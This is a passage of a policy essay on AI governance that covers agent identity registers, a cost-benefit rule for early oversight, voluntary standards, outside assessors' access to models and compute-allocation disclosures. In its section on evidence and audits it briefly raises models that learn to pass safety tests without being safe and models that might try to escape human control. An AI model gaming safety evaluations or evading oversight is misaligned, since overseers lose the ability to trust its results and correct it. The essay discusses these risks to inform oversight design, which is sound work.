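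AlgeriaTech reports that by December 2025 MCP's software kits had 97 million monthly downloads and more than 10,000 MCP servers were active. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads at over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. The growth is real, but downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly.

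Google released Agent2Agent in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could work together. It dealt with authorisation from the start. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists what it can do and how callers must log in. Since July 2025, publishers have been able to sign these cards so that callers can detect a forgery. Google counted more than 50 supporting companies at launch and more than 150 organisations that July. These are counts of supporters, so they cannot be compared with MCP's downloads.

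MCP's designers added authorisation less than five months after the protocol's release and before most of its growth, far sooner than engineers added route checks to BGP. But the 2025 versions left it optional. The rules also cover only whether a program may use a server, not who is responsible for the agent. Flanagan reports that engineers at the November IETF meeting were still discussing whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Two customers may run the same software for very different purposes, so a shop with a complaint needs to know which copy it dealt with.

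### Hadfield's register of agents

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues named the wider project "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems outside the agents that attribute actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm, for example by undoing a transaction. They argued that training an agent to behave well is not enough, because agents of many kinds will have to deal with one another and with strangers. The paper catalogues research directions, with web encryption as a precedent, but does not specify a system.

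One of Chan's co-authors, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, has a more definite plan. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, starts from the way the law handles companies. Someone who wants to sue a company looks up its legal address in a public register and does not have to track down the shareholders. She thinks agents that trade on their own will need "public, durable, and traceable identification" too. Her proposal has four parts:

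1. Legislators decide who is liable for an agent's actions. It could be the user, the developer or, if agents become legal persons, the agent itself, which would then need assets or insurance to pay claims.
2. The law requires each agent to have a public registration that shows whom to sue and where to send the papers.
3. Anyone who does business with an agent must check that its registration is valid, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work.
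4. The government can revoke the registration of an agent that breaks the rules. Others may then no longer deal with it, so revocation works as an "off-switch".

Agent IDs and registration are still proposals. Hadfield notes that the United States has no registration system specifically for AI, although China registers algorithms and chatbots. In August 2026 she and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, hosted a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI laboratories and elsewhere. AI Frontiers published the resulting case for agent IDs and registration.

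In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes relying more on rewards. His register would have three tiers. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier, and the next adds legal protections to encourage voluntary registration. One of these incentives is limited liability, which also encourages people to set up companies. Courts could remove this protection from owners who abuse it.

Hadfield's proposed duty to check an agent's registration would work only when a shop knows it is dealing with an agent. NIST warns that businesses may struggle to tell agents from people, especially when users share their passwords. A register would therefore cover law-abiding companies' agents first and thieves' agents last. It should work better for opening a bank account or signing a large contract, where people already expect identity checks, than for buying a printer.

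A reader's comment on AI Frontiers raises a different objection, that the EU's AI Act already assigns responsibility without a register. A company that puts its name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, takes on the provider's duties. The commenter concedes that this rule covers only high-risk systems and does not help one agent identify another. The rule also does not help a victim who does not know which company was involved, and the main high-risk duties do not apply yet.

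### Which designs would identity rules favour?

A single agent that runs for years under a named owner is easy to register, but many agents do not work like that. Suppose a travel company handles 200 jobs a day and each job uses 50 short-lived copies of an agent. If the law required every copy to be registered, the company would have to file 10,000 registrations a day, and it might redesign its system around a few permanent agents to avoid the paperwork.

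Permanent identities for AI agents could make the system less secure, because a thief can use a stolen key for months. A key that expires after ten minutes is hardly worth stealing. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, proposes a short-lived identity for each agent.

The two aims are compatible if the law registers the operator and lets it issue temporary keys. The travel company would register once, and each copy would carry a key traceable to that registration. SpruceID, a company that sells identity software, favours a similar system, with a lasting identity tied to an organisation and short-lived permissions. However, officials could not suspend one faulty copy themselves. They would have to rely on the company to do it or suspend all its agents. The company would also have to keep records long after the copies had gone.

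Rules could also favour hosted models, which run on a provider's computers, over models that anyone can download. A hosting company can keep agents' keys in secure hardware and record what each agent does. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, has signed its web requests since 2025. People who run a model on their own machines control all the software around it and can switch off the logs. NIST says that agents on users' machines are hard to list centrally and tend to store keys in ordinary files, though it expects people to keep running such agents.

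The effects of identity and registration rules depend on whom the law holds responsible. The developer of a downloadable model does not know who is running it, so a rule that required developers to vouch for every agent would exclude most open models. A rule that held the operator responsible would treat an agent the same way whether its model was hosted or downloaded. These effects are predictions, because no government has yet imposed either rule on agents in general.

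### Privacy, small developers and large platforms

An agent's requests can reveal more about its user than ordinary browsing does. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the agent shows the same identifier to every airline, clinic and recruiter, those companies can combine their records and work out who the person is and what they want.

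An agent could instead show each site a different identifier, with one trusted body able to link them under a court order. Car number plates work similarly, since a passer-by sees only a number while the police can look up the owner. This would protect Maya from shops, but thieves and foreign spies would want the list that links the identifiers, as they wanted American carriers' wiretap records. Hadfield's comparison with companies helps somewhat, because a register that names an insurer or a company that accepts legal claims does not need to name the user.

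Registration could also burden students, hobbyists and small companies, who have no legal department. The basic paperwork probably need not cost much, since Let's Encrypt made web certificates free and automatic. Compulsory insurance would be a bigger obstacle, because insurers have little basis for pricing the risk of an unfamiliar agent from a developer with no track record. Legislators could limit that requirement to agents that handle large sums, which would exempt most hobbyists.

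A current dispute illustrates the objection about large platforms. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users, and complained that the agent did not identify itself. Perplexity replied that the agent was entitled to act as its user could, and accused Amazon of wanting shoppers to keep seeing adverts. Flanagan argues more generally that an agent that compares prices and never sees an advert threatens some existing businesses. A shop that can recognise agents can slow them down, charge them or admit only its partners' agents.

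Hadfield thinks private identity schemes will not be enough, because each one binds only its own members. A public register would reduce the platforms' control over who gets an identity, but a shop could still turn away a registered agent unless the law prohibited this. The register would also give officials the power to shut down an agent, so its owner would need a quick way to appeal. The platforms also have a strong position in the connection protocols. Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation in December 2025, so no single company owns it, but the foundation's founders and backers include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

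### The four questions

Two of the four questions already have answers. MCP, which connects agents to tools and data, was in wide use before there was a standard way to tell a shop who was behind an agent. MCP itself gained authorisation within its first five months.

NIST's project mostly assumes that an organisation knows which agents are on its network. Hadfield assumes that the other party can recognise an agent and that somebody identifiable is responsible for it. These assumptions are reasonable for a company's purchasing agent but doubtful for a downloaded model that logs in with its user's password.

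Nobody can yet say whether identity rules will change which kind of agent becomes most common, because permanent agents, short-lived copies, hosted models and downloaded ones are all still in use. Evidence may come from countries that adopt different rules and from developers' accounts of why they chose a design.

The difficulty of revision is also unknown, though it will probably differ between the protocols and the law. According to the Model Context Protocol project's blog, MCP's maintainers have published five versions in under two years, and in 2026 they added a formal policy for retiring old features. Changing a register set up by statute would take longer. The habit of giving agents passwords may be the hardest thing to change, and the consequences will fall on users like Maya, whose bank has no record that anyone else was involved.

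## Proposals for building early and keeping the result revisable

MCP's maintainers can publish a new version within months, whereas a legislature might need years to amend a statutory register of agents. Collingridge argued that such differences should guide decisions when nobody can foresee a technology's effects. He advised people to prefer choices whose mistakes they can notice quickly and correct easily, to keep alternatives available, and to favour systems that do little damage if a choice turns out badly.

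His advice is incomplete for oversight because the measures that are easiest to withdraw often protect the least. A government can cancel a voluntary reporting form in a day, but the form may never have prevented anything. Officials still have to decide how much protection they would give up to keep a measure easy to withdraw.

### A rule for deciding whether to build now

Suppose building oversight now costs k. With probability p, a dangerous capability arrives before officials who waited could have oversight ready, and it causes a loss of L. With probability q, the early design is wrong, protects nobody, and costs R to replace.

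Early oversight prevents the loss only if the capability arrives early and the design is right. If those two chances are independent, it is worth building now when:

p(1 − q)L > k + qR

Suppose L is 100, p is 0.3, q is 0.5 and k is 5. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. If a wrong design costs 10 to replace, the expected cost is 5 + (0.5 × 10) = 10, so officials should build. If it costs 40 to replace, the expected cost is 25 and they should wait. Building breaks even at a replacement cost of 20.

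| Chance that the early design is wrong | Highest replacement cost at which building now pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | 220 |
| 25% | 70 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 75% | 3 |
| More than 83% | None |

Officials can accept oversight infrastructure that is expensive to replace if they are fairly sure of its design, but if they are mostly guessing, they should build only what they can replace cheaply.

Nobody knows the values of p, q or L, so officials cannot settle a dispute with the formula, but they can use it to find where they disagree. For example, two officials who agree on everything except R may reach opposite conclusions.

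The formula also treats R as fixed, although replacing a design gets more expensive as people adopt it. If R starts at 10 and rises by 10 a year, officials have one year to find and correct the mistake before building early stops being worthwhile. The US government took about a year to correct its chip export rule, but it took 55 years to write an alternative to its reactor criteria.

Faster progress does not necessarily strengthen the case for building early. It makes a dangerous capability more likely to arrive early, but it also makes an early design more likely to be wrong. If p rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and q from 0.5 to 0.8, the benefit falls to 12 and the cost rises to 13, even with a replacement cost of only 10.

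A wrong design may also cause harm, because people may trust it and take risks they would otherwise avoid, or because it may favour a more dangerous technology. But a flawed system may still train inspectors, collect useful records and reduce the cost of building later. The formula omits all these effects. It also adds up costs that fall on different people, since taxpayers may bear k, companies R and the public L.

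### Powers now, duties later

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, try to keep both k and R small. They think AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that governments need a long time to learn to regulate it well. They therefore propose that governments prepare to regulate without yet imposing many rules. These preparations include reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, information-sharing between allies, expertise in testing models, and legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute.

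These measures depend little on how AI develops. An agency that has hired good engineers can move them from one kind of model to another, and a whistleblower law applies whatever the model's architecture.

Winter and Bullock say the burden on AI companies would be negligible and that taxpayers would bear the cost. This is plausible for hiring experts, but less so for the mandatory testing they want governments to be able to run, since a test that takes weeks can delay a release. They also argue that, given the stakes, almost anything that slightly improves the odds is worth its cost, but the same reasoning would justify many of the strict precautionary rules they reject. The larger weakness is that these powers have no effect until a government uses them, and it may be no more willing to do so in 2028 than it was to impose duties in 2026.

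Hadfield also wants governments to build capacity before they write detailed rules, but she would ask more of companies. In July 2023 she, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of the largest models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much compute and data they had used, where the data came from, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. They would not have to pass any test. The register would start just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. Hadfield explains that governments did not know what companies were building above that threshold, and that she expected the threshold to move.

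Businesses could not buy access to an unregistered model, so suspending a model's registration would quickly stop its sale. (Her proposed register of agents works in a similar way.) A government that can suspend a model used by thousands of companies needs good evidence, a fast appeal process and a plan for the hospitals or banks that rely on it.

Hadfield's other idea is a market in regulation. A government would license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. Officials would set the results that these regulators must achieve and let them compete on methods, so a regulator with an outdated test could lose business to one with a better test. But companies might prefer the most lenient regulator, much as issuers of mortgage bonds could shop for a favourable credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. To prevent this, officials would have to measure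 whether each regulator's customers were safe, and they lack a way to do that.

### Voluntary standards

Mueller and Yoo would rely mainly on engineers and companies to write standards and on the market to adopt them. They call this a "second-best" approach. An ideal system would be expert, fast, cheap to enforce and democratically accountable, but they point out that these aims conflict. Public consultation takes time, for example, and the people who know most about AI often work for the companies that make it. Critics should therefore compare voluntary standards with real regulators, not an ideal one.

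Several groups can try different standards at once, and users can drop one that fails without waiting for a legislature. Standards can also cross borders more easily than laws. Mueller and Yoo concede that nobody has to follow standards, that industry may capture the process of setting them, and that a committee may standardise something too soon.

The standards bodies working on the EU AI Act missed their deadline, which counts against the claim that such bodies move quickly. Even web encryption needed pressure from browser makers to become nearly universal. Voluntary standards probably work best where buyers suffer from a bad product and can recognise a good one. If a model helps a stranger attack a hospital, the harm falls on people who never bought the model, so its developer has a weaker commercial reason to adopt a strict standard.

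### Is the target moving too fast?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that anyone can write comprehensive rules yet. Leicht's *A Moving Target* (2025) describes how the EU aimed first at uses of AI and then at large pretraining runs, and how the technology changed each time. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank CFG, similarly warns that the AI Act may commit institutions to a path that AI does not follow.

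Leicht considers two ways around the problem. A government could write rules that suit any kind of AI, such as reporting requirements. He supports these but thinks they are too modest for the largest risks. Alternatively, a government could pass a law now that takes effect only when AI reaches some measurable level. If an expert panel judged when that had happened, the trigger would be vague and companies would not know when to expect it. A precise test would tempt companies to train a model to score just below the threshold. Lawmakers would also get little credit for a law that does nothing until some unknown date.

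These are good objections to a detailed code, but they do not show that waiting is safe. Leicht himself notes that a new method can raise AI's abilities overnight, leaving no time to respond to the effects. By November 2026 he was urging people to design mechanisms immediately. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he expects politicians to try to slow AI down soon, and fears that without a prepared mechanism they will simply shut down a laboratory or ban new models.

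He recommends preparing limits on resources such as compute, safety tests that a company must pass before continuing, and caps on the speed of progress. The two essays are compatible if governments can design a mechanism without enacting it. A draft law is easy to replace, although it protects nobody until a legislature passes it.

In a July 2026 open letter, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called for the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

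### Preparing for a crisis and limiting the damage

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect political opposition to block an effective international agreement on AI until something goes badly wrong. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, their paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, cites the nuclear safety agreements that followed Chernobyl and the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. They recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on what would trigger emergency powers, and giving government AI institutes a formal role in a crisis. They also want engineers to prepare ways to shut down a model quickly. In their case studies, governments responded best when they could use existing institutions and monitoring systems.

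The rush to buy voting machines in the United States before the standards were ready supports the warning about preparation. Wilkinson and colleagues are less convincing about what a crisis will achieve. They studied crises that governments could not ignore, but smaller failures may lead to little action. Parekh (2026), who writes a technology newsletter, found in late September that governments were mostly still debating, drafting and waiting after a summer of incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face. Relying on a disaster to prompt action also means suffering some of the harm that early oversight is meant to prevent.

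Society can instead reduce the damage AI does when oversight fails. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and want it at the centre of policy, along with serious reform of public institutions. They expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI's abilities, which would limit how fast AI transforms society.

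Resilience doesn't require guessing the next architecture. A hospital with tested backups can recover from an attack whether a person, a reasoning model or a looped model carried it out. In the worked example, halving the loss L to 50 would cut the benefit of early oversight to 7.5, below its expected cost of 10. But halving the loss across a whole economy could cost far more than 10. Backups also do little against irreversible harms, such as an engineered epidemic.

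### Evidence before audits

A different objection to early oversight is that auditors may not know what to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science can support it. Accountants can verify a company's cash because everyone agrees what cash is, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model that does well on a safety test may only have learned to pass it. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that companies' claims about safety are usually too vague to prove or disprove.

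She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could help set standards, and readers could judge the investigators' work, which is much harder when investigators publish only a verdict.

Cotra is right that a checklist written today could give false confidence, as ratings for computers without network connections did. Her argument applies less to facts that investigators can already check, such as how many chips a company runs or whether it switched on a monitor it had promised. Auditors can start by checking these while researchers work on harder measurements.

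### Ways to make a mistake cheaper

A performance standard can still apply when designs change because it specifies a result. The NRC's Part 53, for example, can apply to a reactor that nobody has invented yet. But somebody must be able to test the result, and few tests can show that an unfamiliar AI model is safe. Until there are more such tests, a company has to guess what evidence a regulator will accept. Large companies can afford lawyers to help them guess and staff to influence what the regulator accepts.

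Legislators can also let an agency set the numbers in a rule, as the EU did with its compute threshold. This makes revision quicker but planning harder, since a company that begins a two-year project may not know whether the rule will cover the project by the time it ends. Regulators may come to share the views of the few companies they deal with every week, especially if they hope to work for one later. A new administration can also use the agency's power to weaken the rule quickly.

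An expiry date forces legislators to renew a rule or let it lapse, so an obsolete rule does not survive through neglect. But a useful rule can lapse too. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protected companies that shared information about attacks, expired on 30 September 2025 during a budget deadlock, and Congress did not revive it until November. Companies may also delay spending on compliance with a rule they expect to disappear. An expiry date also cannot undo design choices made to comply with the rule. Weak encryption stayed in technical standards long after the government relaxed the export restrictions that put it there.

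Engineers can make parts of a system easier to replace by connecting them through a fixed interface. If every company stores its safety records in the same format, an auditor can install a better analysis program without asking the companies to rebuild anything. But the format then becomes hard to change, as the format of internet addresses did, and whoever controls it has power over everyone who uses it. Intruders may also target a connection that all inspectors share.

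Gathering evidence first lowers q, the chance of building the wrong thing. In the worked example with a replacement cost of 40, building at once was a mistake. Suppose officials first spend 2 on research that cuts q from 0.5 to 0.2. The benefit rises to 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24 and the cost falls to 5 + 2 + (0.2 × 40) = 15, so building is now worthwhile. If the research takes so long that oversight is ready in time for only two-thirds of the cases it could have covered, the benefit falls to 16, barely above the cost. Companies that dislike the likely result can also prolong the delay by asking for more research.

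### Access for outside assessors

What outsiders can learn about an AI model depends on what the company lets them see. An assessor with the least access can only send questions to a finished model and read a short description of it. An assessor with the most access can examine the model's internal workings and the company's detailed records. More access can reveal more, but it takes up employees' time and can delay a release.

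Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR had little access when they reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* is based solely on the report's internal version. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers have to take into account that the company being judged could have blocked the review.

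Anthropic has since described fuller access for independent evaluators, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. METR has also published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that developers lose control of advanced AI.

Terms of access, which set what an assessor may see and publish, are a good candidate for settling early. They leave open which tests to run, so researchers can replace a poor test without renegotiating access to records. A company can also try the terms with one evaluator before any legislature makes them compulsory. The terms may still need to change as models change, since access to reasoning text is less useful if a model writes less of it.

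Better access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. Cotra accepts that limited staff time and companies' trade secrets will keep some of it out of published reports. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, described the method but left out the investigators' prompts. The more a report leaves out, the more readers must trust the evaluator's judgement. As long as access is voluntary, an evaluator may also hesitate to offend the company that grants it.

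### A log of how companies use their chips

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between research, customers and safety work. Both belong to the AI Futures Project. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of job, who ran it, which chips it used and for how long.
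2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of the projects it has classed as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In Larsen and Dean's invented example, a company uses 66 per cent of its compute to improve capabilities. A limit could reduce that to 20 per cent, with the freed compute going mainly to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year. They think this would probably not be enough by itself, and say they are not very confident in any single detail.

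Companies could start logging their compute use before anyone agrees on a limit. Larsen and Dean argue that a tested system would make later regulation quicker to write and easier to apply. Lifland (2026) adds in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI needs such records, including plans that restrict something other than compute. For instance, if a company must keep its newest model out of its own research for three months, an inspector has to know that the model is not running on unrecorded chips.

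The log is also fairly easy to revise. If officials change their minds about what counts as capabilities research, they can re-sort the old records without new equipment. The records might also give warning of a change in how companies develop AI. Leicht argued in 2025 that public information about chips could not have predicted the move to reasoning models, but a log divided by type of job might have shown it starting.

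The two obvious ways to cheat are to leave some computing out of the records and to label capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen (2026) concede on the proposal's website that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent. They suggest putting the disclosures in the safety framework that California already requires, and later in financial reports, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

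Starting late may also be less hopeless than it was for network routing. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres to let rival countries check each other's compute. If it worked, p would fall, and governments would have less reason to commit to an early design. The proposal is still a working paper, but companies could begin keeping ordinary logs now.

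Classification is the hardest part to get right. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely, and some work makes a model both safer and more useful. Their scheme would count such work as capabilities research, so a tight limit could discourage some of the safety research it was supposed to protect. The share of compute is also only a proxy for progress, so a company could stay under the cap and still speed up if researchers learn to make the same advances with fewer experiments.
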